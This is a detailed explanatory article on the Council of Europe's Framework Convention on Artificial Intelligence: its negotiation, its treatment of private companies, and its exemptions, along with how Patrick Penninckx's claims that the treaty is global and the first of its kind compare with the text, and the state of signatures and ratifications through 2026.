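# Patrick Penninckx on the Council of Europe's AI convention as the first global binding AI treaty

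## Penninckx's role and the negotiation with non-European states, 2019 to March 2024

Patrick Penninckx is a Belgian former official of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. He headed its department for digital policy while governments negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty under which states commit to holding AI to standards of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and Penninckx presented it to companies and parliamentarians as a global instrument. Eleven non-member states helped write the treaty, which is one factor in whether it can be called global.

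### Career and office

Penninckx came to AI late in his career. His Council of Europe *Curriculum Vitae*, dated August 2020, begins with a degree in political and social sciences from Leuven and five years with the International Young Christian Workers. He joined the Council's youth directorate in 1989, then worked in political affairs and personnel policy before becoming a special adviser to the Secretary General and Deputy Secretary General. From 2009 he ran the Pompidou Group, the Council's drug policy forum, and advised on internal reform. He took over the Information Society Department in 2014.

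That department covered freedom of expression, the media, internet governance, data protection, cybercrime and AI. Penninckx was also responsible for partnerships with business. His official Council of Europe biography, *Patrick Penninckx*, described him as an "outspoken public speaker promoting the Council of Europe values and achievements". Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador, chaired the treaty negotiations, and governments decided the text.

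Penninckx later headed the Digital Development and Governance Department, according to his speaker biography for a communications conference, Boussias Events' *Patrick Penninckx*. He has since left the Council of Europe and is Secretary General of the European Seniors' Union, which works within the network of the centre-right European People's Party. It is unclear who heads the department now.

### The organisation and its treaties

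Ten western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to uphold human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. Countries outside Europe have joined some other Council treaties, notably the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and Convention 108 on data protection. Its officials had these precedents in mind when they spoke of a global AI treaty.

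A government usually joins such a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which formally states its intention to join but does not yet bind it to the treaty's duties. Signing still has some effect. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023), a record of written questions in the Dutch lower house, the government explained that after signing, the Netherlands could not act against the treaty's object and purpose. The signatory then ratifies the treaty, which means it agrees to be bound and becomes a Party (the European Union's equivalent is "approval"). The Framework Convention enters into force, and so begins to bind its Parties, after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. Accession allows a state to join in one step, without signing first.

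Under the convention's final clauses, a non-member state that took part in the drafting may sign without an invitation. Any other non-member state has to wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited to accede, which requires the consent of every Party. Governments outside Europe therefore had a reason to join the negotiation even if they had little to say about the text.

### From a pan-European idea to an open treaty

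The project initially had a narrower, European scope. In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a legal framework was feasible. The speech in the Council's *Opening of the 1st meeting of the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence* noted that companies, governments and other groups had issued nearly two hundred ethical charters on AI, all of them instruments of self-regulation. It described the committee's task as looking beyond these charters and protecting rights "at the pan-European level", and mentioned no ambition outside Europe.

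Non-member states took part from the start. The United States, Canada and Japan attended the CAHAI, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study for the Global Public Policy Institute. One of the committee's two reports of December 2020 contained case studies of Israel, Japan and Mexico. Both reports favoured a binding instrument, and most respondents to a public consultation in spring 2021 agreed. A minority, many of them from companies and technical bodies, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. The CAHAI delivered its outline of a treaty in December 2021 and dissolved.

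Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), began work in 2022 and held its first plenary in Rome that April. On 30 June 2022 the ministers' deputies instructed it to draft a binding convention that set out shared principles, left room for innovation and was "open to participation by non-member States". *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that followed the talks, reproduces these instructions. The convention was therefore meant to be open to countries outside the Council well before Penninckx began to publicize that openness.

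Progress was deliberately slow at first because the European Union was still writing its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Hoxtell reports that officials of the European Commission, which negotiates for the EU, held the talks back until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022. According to the Dutch government's answers in the Tweede Kamer record, the CAI rearranged its agenda to take up the closing provisions, the preamble, oversight and international cooperation first, because the EU's position on these depended least on the AI Act. It reached the general provisions, principles and safeguards in April 2023, and turned at the start of June to risk assessment and the use of AI in government and in the supply of goods and services.

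In May 2023, the heads of state and government of the member states met in Reykjavik for the organisation's fourth summit and committed to finishing the convention as a priority. A consolidated working draft followed in July. The CAI completed its second reading in December and agreed on the text on 14 March 2024. A statement the next day called the result a "first-of-a-kind treaty" (Council of Europe, 2025).

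### The eleven non-member states

Seven of the eleven were in the Americas: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay. The others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See, the only one located in Europe. They joined at different times and with different status. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States are observer states, with standing access to the Council of Europe's work. Israel is not an observer state but was also an early participant. Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, told ministers at the United Nations that several more countries had applied for observer status in the talks and that others would be welcome.

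Deputy Secretary General Bjørn Berge announced in October 2023 that Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay had joined the negotiations that week. He was speaking in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting. The captions in IGF's *Shaping AI to ensure Respect for Human Rights and Democracy* (2023) also record his appeal to other "like-minded countries" to join while there was still time. Australia seems to have been the last non-European state to join, since it is missing from a list that Penninckx showed in December 2023 but appears in the Council of Europe's announcement of May 2024.

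Only the 46 member states formally had votes in the CAI, but the non-member states had nearly equal standing in drafting the text. After the secretariat wrote a first "zero draft", the CAI created a drafting group in early 2023 to propose changes to it. The Dutch government told parliament that this group consisted of all the potential Parties, namely the member states, the participating non-member states and the European Union. The plenary debated the group's proposals and decided on them.

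The Latin American delegations that joined in October 2023 had about five months before negotiations ended, and the draft had already been debated for a year. The United States had taken part since the CAHAI. Hoxtell finds that the United States and the European Commission jointly dominated the negotiation, and the visible non-European influence on the treaty is largely American, with support from Canada and Japan.

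A smaller change to the preamble fits the inclusion of more states. The Council of Europe's revised zero draft recognised the value of cooperation between the Parties, and the final draft of March 2024 extended this to cooperation with "other States sharing the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024). The negotiations were confidential, so it is hard to say which delegation wanted the addition.

### The bargain over private companies

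The hardest question was whether the treaty should bind states to regulate companies, or only to control their own use of AI. Hoxtell describes two competing designs. Under an "opt-in" model, companies would fall outside the treaty unless a state chose to include them. An "opt-out" model would have covered companies from the beginning, while letting a state exempt them. (The labels are slippery: other writers use "opt-out" for the American position, since it let states out of a duty to apply the treaty's provisions directly to companies.)

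The United States said from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. This was mostly because Congress had passed no general AI law and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies, so American negotiators had no domestic authority to promise more. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

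EU officials answered that a treaty that did not cover companies would miss much of AI's effect on society. They wanted the text to make clear that both public bodies and businesses have responsibilities. The opt-out model also matched the AI Act, which covers both. The dispute was still unresolved in January 2024, two months before the negotiations ended, when Euractiv reported that the EU was preparing to push back against an exemption for the private sector. Civil society groups took a harder line than the Commission, arguing that most of the risk to human rights comes from the way companies design and use AI.

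The American side largely prevailed. The final text lets each Party choose how to deal with companies but requires it to declare its choice, a condition the Commission secured. In *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI governance*, Javadi attributes the EU's retreat to fear that the United States would walk out. That is plausible, but the EU also had little to lose, because companies on its market would have to obey the AI Act regardless of the treaty. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU states, along with the Commission, had already decided that wide membership mattered more than a demanding text that few countries would join. Companies hardly needed to lobby. Meta, Microsoft and IBM took part, but business attendance at plenaries fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

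The presence of non-European states in the negotiation made the treaty easier to join and weaker in its rules for companies, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Dutch government wanted states outside the Council of Europe to sign and ratify the treaty because it could then reach further than the AI Act. It also hoped that even countries that did not join might copy the treaty.

The United States did not always seek a looser text or get its way. It wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because it reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on their security services or stay out. EU states considered national security their own responsibility and gave the Commission no mandate to include it. The United States gave way, and the final text exempts national security activities.

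### Who was kept out of the drafting

The drafting group excluded non-governmental organisations. In January 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, AlgorithmWatch, Global Partners Digital and Fair Trials protested in a joint statement. They wrote that they had contributed to the Council of Europe's work on AI for more than two years and were "concerned about the recent decision". They asked the secretariat to let them at least observe the drafting sessions.

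Javadi writes that the exclusion came at Washington's request. The officials Hoxtell interviewed defended it by saying that states would work faster and speak more candidly on their own, and that negotiating positions had been leaking. Hoxtell also points to a Council of Europe rule that outside bodies can attend only after the member states formally admit them by consensus. That rule cannot explain the exclusion of AlgorithmWatch and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which the CAI had already admitted as observers, though it may have kept other organisations away.

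The Dutch government argued in its defence that admitted organisations could still propose wording in the plenary, where the CAI took its decisions. They could, but their influence was limited because the drafting group's papers were classified, which prevented them from consulting their own members, and because drafts reached them with little time for comment. Hoxtell finds that they did win some points, including a requirement to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

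### Penninckx's talks in 2023

Few of Penninckx's own words about the treaty survive from these months. The fullest passage comes from his June 2023 keynote at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. According to the live captions in EuroDIG Wiki's *Patrick Penninckx* (2023), he said the organisation's work "is not limited to a specific geographical scope". He said it had developed the cybercrime convention with the wider world in view, and that "the same goes for artificial intelligence". He made the point in passing, in a speech mostly about the future of digital society, and did not name any of the negotiating countries.

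Only Council of Europe notices document his appearances before parliamentarians. On 6 July 2023 he spoke at a hearing of the Flemish Parliament's economy committee in Brussels, together with Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven. The Council of Europe (2023) had announced that the hearing would cover the risks of AI to human rights and the rule of law, and progress on the convention. On 14 September he met members of the European Parliament from several political groups at the European Parliamentary Association. The Council of Europe (2023) reported that he explained the CAI's mandate and its cooperation with the EU, outlined the draft, and discussed harmful uses of AI and possible remedies. Neither notice quotes him or includes a claim about global reach.

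In Kyoto that October, Schneider and Berge argued for the treaty, and Berge spoke of its "potential for a truly global reach". Penninckx is recorded as taking part in a different session four days later, on AI and the environment. The Council of Europe's *Networking session on "Artificial Intelligence and Environment" at the UN IGF 2023* (2023) lists him as moderator, whereas IGF (2023) lists him among the speakers. In February he had moderated a webinar on the same theme, which the Japanese government supported and the CAI secretariat held alongside a negotiating session.

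Penninckx made the global argument himself in *Council of Europe AI policies*, a set of slides from December 2023 (Penninckx, 2023). Under the heading "Global character of the Framework Convention", he gave two reasons for calling the treaty global: it would be open to non-member states, and all five observer states and five other non-member states had "actively and constructively engaged" in the talks. He saw a "window of opportunity" for standards with "a potential global reach", and a level playing field for AI businesses in like-minded countries.

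Penninckx's wording is close to Berge's in Kyoto, and more careful than the word "global" alone suggests. He was describing the treaty's potential, before any state could sign it. The ten countries on his slide included none from Africa and only Japan and Israel from Asia. He also left out the dispute over private companies, which was still unsettled and would determine whether the most powerful of the ten took part.

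## What Penninckx claimed in May 2024, tested against the treaty text

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024. Four days later, Penninckx presented it in Strasbourg at a workshop for digital companies and their trade associations. In his slides, *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Penninckx, 2024), he called the treaty a "Global Instrument for AI governance". The text was already final, so each of his claims can be compared with the articles.

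### The case he made to companies

Penninckx repeated the two arguments from his December 2023 slides, that the treaty is open to non-member states and that such states took part in drafting it, and added Australia to the list of those taking part. The May slides no longer called the treaty's global reach "potential", although no state could sign it until September.

He also told the companies that 68 observers from civil society, business and academia had followed the negotiations. The slide listed about two dozen of the Council of Europe's partner companies and industry bodies, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He presented the treaty as following earlier conventions on data protection, bioethics and cybercrime, which the slides described as "pioneering global legally binding standards".

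The observers are weak evidence of global reach. Most of the organisations on the slide are European or American, and none belonged to the drafting group. A policy brief from the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi, 2026) points out that China, India, Russia and most of the Global South could not take part in the negotiations, which may damage the treaty's legitimacy outside Europe.

The earlier conventions are better evidence, but their record is mixed and shows that an open treaty can remain a European one. Countries outside the Council of Europe have joined the cybercrime and data protection conventions, but none has joined the bioethics convention of 1997, although it too was open to the non-member states that had helped to draft it.

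### Whether it was the first

The word "first" does not appear in the slides. The nearest word is "pioneering", which covers all four subjects on which the Council of Europe has written treaties. No English-language source has turned up in which Penninckx calls the AI convention the first of its kind. He may have said it in French or Dutch, or in an untranscribed talk.

The claim comes from the Council of Europe itself. Its announcement of the adoption used the phrase "first-ever international legally binding treaty". The following month, Octavian Sofransky, a digital governance adviser at the Council of Europe, used a broader noun, calling the convention "the first legally binding international instrument in this field" in *Discussion about the international digital governance processes and initiatives* (Sofransky, 2024). A Council of Europe web page calls it a "first-of-its-kind global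 legally binding instrument". Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation in the negotiations, also described it in May 2025 as the first binding international treaty on AI, according to a summary by Digital Watch, which reports on internet governance.

The choice between "treaty" and "instrument" matters because of the EU's AI Act. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on the day Penninckx spoke, and it came into force in August 2024, before any state could sign the convention. It binds companies and public bodies in 27 countries, in far more detail than the convention does. But it is a regulation, which the EU makes for its own members and no outside country can sign. Davies (2024), in *Council of Europe adopts first binding international AI treaty*, drew this contrast on the day the convention was adopted. The convention can therefore still be called the "first treaty" despite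 the Act, but "first legally binding international instrument" is more doubtful, since a law that applies across 27 states is arguably international.

Several international texts on AI are older than the convention. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and UNESCO adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. The drafters used both, and they took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. Neither text legally binds governments, so neither counts as an earlier binding agreement.

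Convention 108, the 1981 data protection treaty, is a harder case. It is binding and covers the "automatic processing" of personal data. A bank that scores loan applicants with machine learning is processing their data automatically, so the treaty already governed much of what people now call AI. But Convention 108 has no rule for AI that causes harm without using personal data. A program that produces false news reports during an election could fall outside it, while the Framework Convention requires states to protect democratic processes from such uses. The Framework Convention is therefore the first treaty devoted to AI, but not the first to bind states in their use of it.

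### What the treaty requires

The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but how much its duties demand is a separate matter. Most of them follow one formula, which appears throughout the official text from the Council of Europe (2024): "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures". The main ones are these:

- Each Party must keep the use of AI consistent with its existing human rights obligations, and must try to prevent AI from undermining elections, courts and other democratic institutions.
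- It must give effect to a set of principles, including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.
- People whose rights an AI system has violated must have an effective remedy. They must be able to complain to an authority and to obtain enough information to contest a decision.
- The Party must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their life, and must consider whether to ban certain uses.
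- It must give one or more independent bodies the job of overseeing compliance.

"Adopt or maintain" means a government may rely on laws it already has. The Council of Europe's explanatory report treats new and existing measures as equally sufficient, and accepts non-binding measures such as guidance and industry agreements. It also explains that the treaty is meant to apply existing human rights to AI, not create new ones. This is compatible with Penninckx telling the companies that the convention aimed at "filling-in any legal gaps". However, a state with good human rights law on paper might have little to change.

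Some articles are even weaker. States must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations already require them. They must "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The article on safe innovation only calls on states to set up controlled environments for testing.

On risk assessment, Penninckx's slides described a stronger duty than the treaty contains. They listed an "obligation for relevant AI actors" to assess the effects of their systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The article in the Council of Europe (2024) English text places the duty on the state, which must have measures for assessing and reducing risk. A state could meet it by requiring every developer to assess its systems, but it could also choose something looser, and a company would then have no obligation that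 came from the treaty.

### The choice over private companies

In his slide on scope, Penninckx told the companies that the convention "applies to both public and private sectors". This is only loosely true, and it omits the compromise that had nearly divided the negotiators.

Article 3 requires each Party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time.

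If a ministry hires a firm to run software that decides housing benefit claims, the treaty applies because the firm is doing the work of a public authority. If the same firm sells landlords a program for screening tenants, the treaty's effect depends on the country. In a state that has chosen to apply the treaty's rules to private companies, the rules on transparency, remedies and risk cover the program. In a state that has chosen to use other measures, the government must still address the risk of discrimination, but it could do so through existing housing law or even a voluntary code. The Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that new legislation is not necessarily required and that voluntary measures can count.

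A company in the audience could thus have left thinking that the treaty would cover it everywhere. A November 2024 speech in the Council of Europe's *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024) also shortened the point, describing the principles as applicable to public and private systems.

### Exclusions and reservations

Penninckx did tell the companies, in the slides, that the treaty had "limited exemptions" for national security and research and did not cover national defence.

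The treaty excludes defence completely, in wording taken from the Council of Europe's founding statute. For national security, a Party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to AI that protects its security interests, but it may do so. This exemption depends on the activity, not the organisation, so it can also cover a private contractor working for an intelligence service. The treaty still covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security. International law, including human rights law, continues to apply to security uses.

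The research exclusion covers systems not yet made available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights, as a trial of facial recognition on a public street might. "Limited" is a fair description of this exclusion, but less so of the one for national security, because each government will initially decide what its security interests include, and the treaty provides no outside judge to review that decision.

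The rules on reservations are stricter. A reservation is a statement that lets a state join a treaty while excluding or changing part of it. The convention permits only one, for federal states whose central government lacks the constitutional power to impose some measures on its regions. The central government remains bound and must recommend the treaty's provisions to the regional authorities. No state can exclude the article on remedies, for example. But the declaration on private companies has much of the effect that a reservation would have had, and a Party can leave the treaty by giving about three months' notice.

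### Review without a court

A Conference of the Parties, with representatives of the governments that have joined, will review how the treaty is working. Each Party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and regularly after that, on what it has done about both public and private uses of AI. The Conference can discuss problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret an article. These recommendations are not legally binding, but Parties are expected to take them into account in good faith, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report.

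The treaty sets no fixed timetable for meetings. If two Parties disagree about what an article means, they must negotiate or use another peaceful method. The Conference can help if they agree to involve it, but it cannot impose a settlement or a penalty.

The convention also has no court of its own, and the European Court of Human Rights will not rule on breaches of it. A person in France whom an algorithm has treated unfairly could still complain to that court if the treatment also violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Someone in a country outside Europe, such as Japan or Canada, would have no such route and would depend on the strength of domestic courts and of the national oversight body that the treaty requires.

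### The criticism and the replies

Some of the criticism that the text is weak came from within the negotiation. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had representatives in the EU delegation. In March 2024, as the talks were ending, it warned that the provisions were so general and largely declarative that countries would apply them differently. It considered the draft a missed opportunity to create a strong legal framework.

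PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, had earlier asked for a binding instrument that would address everyone involved with AI and include mechanisms to ensure that states implemented it. In April 2024 it unanimously welcomed the draft and wanted the treaty in force as soon as possible, but it regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

Global Government Forum's *First global AI treaty signed by US, UK and EU governments* reports criticism from Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who spoke to Reuters when the treaty opened for signature. Fanucci argued that the treaty's obligations were too broad and had too many caveats to be legally certain or effectively enforceable. Fanucci also objected to the national security exemption and the lighter treatment of companies.

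The drafters say they intended the principles to be general. The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes them as requirements that states can apply flexibly as circumstances change, and cites the differences between the Parties' legal systems. Penninckx gave the companies a similar reason, saying that the convention operated at a high level and did not regulate the technology itself so that it would remain "future-proof". The drafters insist that states' duty regarding companies is binding, even though states can choose how to meet it, and they expect those that have chosen the looser route to develop their approach over time. The treaty's preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues. Thomas Schneider, who had chaired the talks, discussed the convention on a panel at EuroDIG in June 2024. Digital Watch's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* records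 the panel's view that the treaty was only the beginning of a system of rules.

The reply has some force, because human rights treaties are usually general and the European Convention on Human Rights has governed technologies that nobody had imagined in 1950. But it could do so because a court spent decades deciding what its short articles meant in particular cases. The Framework Convention is also general and has no such court, and its explanatory report is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation. Unless the Conference of the Parties or national judges take on the work of interpreting it, countries seem likely to read the same article differently, as the Supervisor predicted.

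### Who may join, and how

Penninckx's first argument for calling the treaty global was that it is "open to non-member States". In a September 2024 notice, PACE put this more strongly, describing the treaty as "open to all states worldwide". Pejčinović Burić was more careful, calling it an open treaty with a potentially global reach.

Articles 30 and 31 support the more careful wording, because only the non-member states that helped draft the treaty can join without an invitation. Kenya, which did not help draft it, would need one. Mexico took part in the negotiations, so it could have signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. It could then ratify once its constitutional procedure was complete, and its ratification could count towards the number needed to bring the treaty into force.

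Kenya did not take part and must first wait for other states to bring the treaty into force. Under the procedure in a Council of Europe note on accession (2025), Kenya's foreign minister would then normally write to the Secretary General to request an invitation. The secretariat would consult all 46 member states, including those that had not joined the treaty, and any non-member Parties. A group of diplomats would examine the request before it went to the Committee of Ministers, where it would need a two-thirds majority. Every Party would also have to consent.

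An invitation is valid for five years. If Kenya accepted one and deposited its accession document on 10 March, the treaty would bind it from 1 July, the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Like Mexico, it would have to contribute to the cost of the Conference of the Parties. Kenya would probably have no say in that body's rules of procedure, because the existing Parties must adopt them within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

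The articles list no conditions a country must meet to be invited, though the preamble's reference to states with the same values hints at one. Sofransky similarly described the cybercrime and data protection conventions as available to countries "that share our values". A government with a poor human rights record could therefore expect at least one Party to object, and the drafters may well have wanted that. Any state may ask to join, but those that did not take part in the drafting have no right to join.

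## Signatures and ratifications from Vilnius to December 2026

The Framework Convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. According to the Council of Europe, ten signatories signed that day: seven member states (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom), Israel, the United States and the European Union. Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, hoped that these signatures would be "followed quickly by ratifications". Two years later only the European Union had ratified the treaty, and it was not in force.

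Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor, signed for the United Kingdom, as the Law Gazette reported, and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, signed for the EU. Eunews quotes the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, celebrating on X: "The European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global". She overstated the treaty's reach, because it shares a definition of AI and a general approach with the AI Act but does not extend the Act's detailed rules to other countries.

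Lithuania hosted the ceremony but did not sign, and neither did any other EU state, because the Union was signing for all 27.

There are no known remarks by Penninckx on the signing or the pace of ratification. The Council of Europe's news items on its AI work mention him only in connection with events in 2023.

### Later signatures

Eleven more states had signed by mid-2026. The dates below come from the convention's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

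| Signatory | Date | Member state? | Total signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montenegro | 5 November 2024 | Yes | 11 |
| Canada and Japan | 11 February 2025 | No | 13 |
| Liechtenstein | 27 February 2025 | Yes | 14 |
| Switzerland | 27 March 2025 | Yes | 15 |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | Yes | 16 |
| Uruguay | 2 September 2025 | No | 17 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 9 December 2025 | Yes | 18 |
| Armenia | 27 January 2026 | Yes | 19 |
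| North Macedonia | 8 May 2026 | Yes | 20 |
| Albania | 15 June 2026 | Yes | 21 |

Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Their signatures meant that every G7 country was covered, if France, Germany and Italy count through the EU. No G20 member has signed since. Uruguay is the only country outside the Council of Europe to have signed after that month, and six of the eleven non-member states that helped write the treaty have not signed.

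In early June 2026 the Council of Europe's web page listed 20 signatories, including the European Union, which was also the only Party. Albania then became the 21st signatory. The Dutch database still showed 21 signatories and one Party on 23 October. It could have been missing a very recent ratification, because the change log in Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* shows that Dutch officials took between four days and a month to enter each new signature or ratification. But for the treaty to be in force by early December, the last necessary ratification would have had to arrive by the end of August, and the October list would almost certainly have included it.

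Several online pages misreport the treaty's signatures and ratifications. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to report that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would enter into force that November. None of the three had ratified it, and France is leaving the matter to the EU. Other pages count the Holy See as a signatory, although it only took part in the negotiations. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists Montenegro among the states that signed in Vilnius, but Montenegro signed two months later. An undated Council of Europe leaflet contains no such factual error, but its phrase "A global framework in place" could easily suggest that the treaty already applies.

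### How the European Union approved the treaty

The EU took twenty months to move from signature to approval. The Commission proposed approval on 3 June 2025. The European Parliament gave its required consent on 11 March 2026, with 455 votes in favour, 101 against and 74 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote. EU governments adopted the final decision on 21 April. The Union deposited its approval on 15 May in Chișinău, where the Committee of Ministers was meeting (Council of Europe, 2026).

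EU member states such as France and Germany will not ratify the convention separately, because under the EU's founding treaties only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules. The AI Act sets such rules for the whole EU market and covers many of the same subjects as the convention. EU ministers therefore concluded, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), that "only the Union should become a party". Jasper Finke had made the same point a year earlier, speaking in a personal capacity in a session transcribed in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

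Approval seems likely to change little inside the EU. Under the decision, the Union will implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. In the declaration on private companies that the treaty requires, the EU chose to apply the convention's principles and obligations to these companies, also through the AI Act. A company that complies with EU law should not face separate duties under the convention.

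Norway made the same choice when it signed in Vilnius. Ukraine chose the looser option of "other appropriate measures" and declared that the treaty would not apply in territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained control. These are the only three declarations on companies so far. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, whose objections led to the treaty offering a choice, can wait until they ratify to announce theirs.

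The decision also points to a coming dispute over voting in the Conference of the Parties, because the convention does not set the number of votes each Party will have. The EU wants 27, one for each of its member states. Even if all twenty other signatories joined with one vote each, the EU could outvote them combined. The other Parties may well object, and any one of them could block the plan, because the Conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. As a fallback, EU ministers want the Commission to propose letting the 27 states join alongside the EU.

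That fallback could eventually produce many European ratifications, but it cannot help bring the treaty into force, because the Conference will settle its voting rules only after that.

### The missing ratifications

Article 30 of the convention (*Convenio Marco del Consejo de Europa sobre Inteligencia Artificial*) requires five ratifications for entry into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is a signatory, so its approval counts as one of the five. It does not count towards the three because the EU is not itself a member state, although it acts for 27 countries that are.

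Four more ratifications are therefore needed, and at least three must come from the 19 Council of Europe member states outside the EU. Fourteen of those states had signed by the beginning of June 2026, and Albania became the fifteenth. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not signed.

If the United States, Canada, Japan and Uruguay all ratified now, the treaty would have its five ratifications but would still not enter into force, because too few would be from Council of Europe member states. It could enter into force without any large country. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, which have a combined population of about half a million, could satisfy the member-state condition on their own, and any other signatory could then supply the last ratification.

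The usual three-month wait would follow, so if four signatories ratified during December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027.

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Penninckx and his colleagues often cited as a precedent, also needed five ratifications to enter into force. It opened for signature in November 2001 and reached five ratifications in March 2004, a little under 28 months later. The AI treaty has one after 27 months. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first five states to ratify the cybercrime convention were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania, and all but Albania now belong to the EU and so cannot ratify the AI treaty themselves. The EU's decision to join as a single Party gave the treaty its only ratification but ruled out separate ratifications by the countries that might have ratified soonest.

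In its resolution of 24 June 2026, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) urged member and observer states to sign and ratify the treaty so that it could enter into force rapidly. It also encouraged other countries to ask to accede once they had the opportunity. The appeal has no legal force, and 27 of the 46 member states could not act on it without a change in the EU's position.

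### Norway and Switzerland

Ratification looks easier for Norway than for many other signatories, since it has already settled how it will treat private companies. Norway also belongs to the European Economic Area, through which it, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt most EU single-market law. The EU has marked the AI Act as relevant to that area. Once the three countries have adopted the Act into national law, they could implement the convention largely as the EU does. All three have signed the convention, but none had ratified it by October 2026. Their three ratifications would be exactly enough to meet the member-state condition.

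Seven other signatories (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine) are candidates for EU membership. They too have a reason to bring their laws closer to the AI Act, although Georgia's progress towards membership has stalled. If the missing ratifications come soon, they seem most likely to be from these smaller states and the EU's close neighbours.

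Switzerland has prepared more visibly than most, but its procedure is slow. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the convention in March 2025, after the government had decided to bring it into Swiss law. According to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI* (2026), a presentation from Bern University of Applied Sciences, the convention will mainly cover public bodies in Switzerland. The government wants to make most changes sector by sector and reserve general rules for areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It gave the justice ministry until the end of 2026 to prepare draft legislation for public consultation.

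Swiss work on implementing the convention continued in autumn 2026. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) reported on 28 October that the government was relying on the convention for its approach to AI, and that a stocktaking exercise would show where public authorities used AI and where the risks lay. Officials also prepared papers for a workshop with outside participants, which the Swiss Federal Administration published as *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention*. The papers cover nine subjects, including impact assessments, "red lines" for unacceptable uses, automated decisions about individuals, and supervision.

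This is a serious effort to work out what the treaty would require, which may be partly why it is taking so long. After the consultation, the government must send a bill to parliament, and opponents can then force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Ratification before 2028 seems unlikely.

### The United Kingdom

The British government faces fewer formal obstacles. It must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and can normally ratify if neither House objects. In September 2024, UKAuthority's *UK signs up to international treaty on AI safety* reported that the convention would go to Parliament and that the Ministry of Justice expected the treaty to enhance existing laws such as the Online Safety Act.

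In January 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that the convention sought to establish "a clear international baseline" for AI. On 3 February Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called these "fine words" and asked when the government would ratify the convention and how it planned to implement it (Parallel Parliament, *AI Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). He asked much the same questions on 23 June (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*), which suggests that he had not received a date in February.

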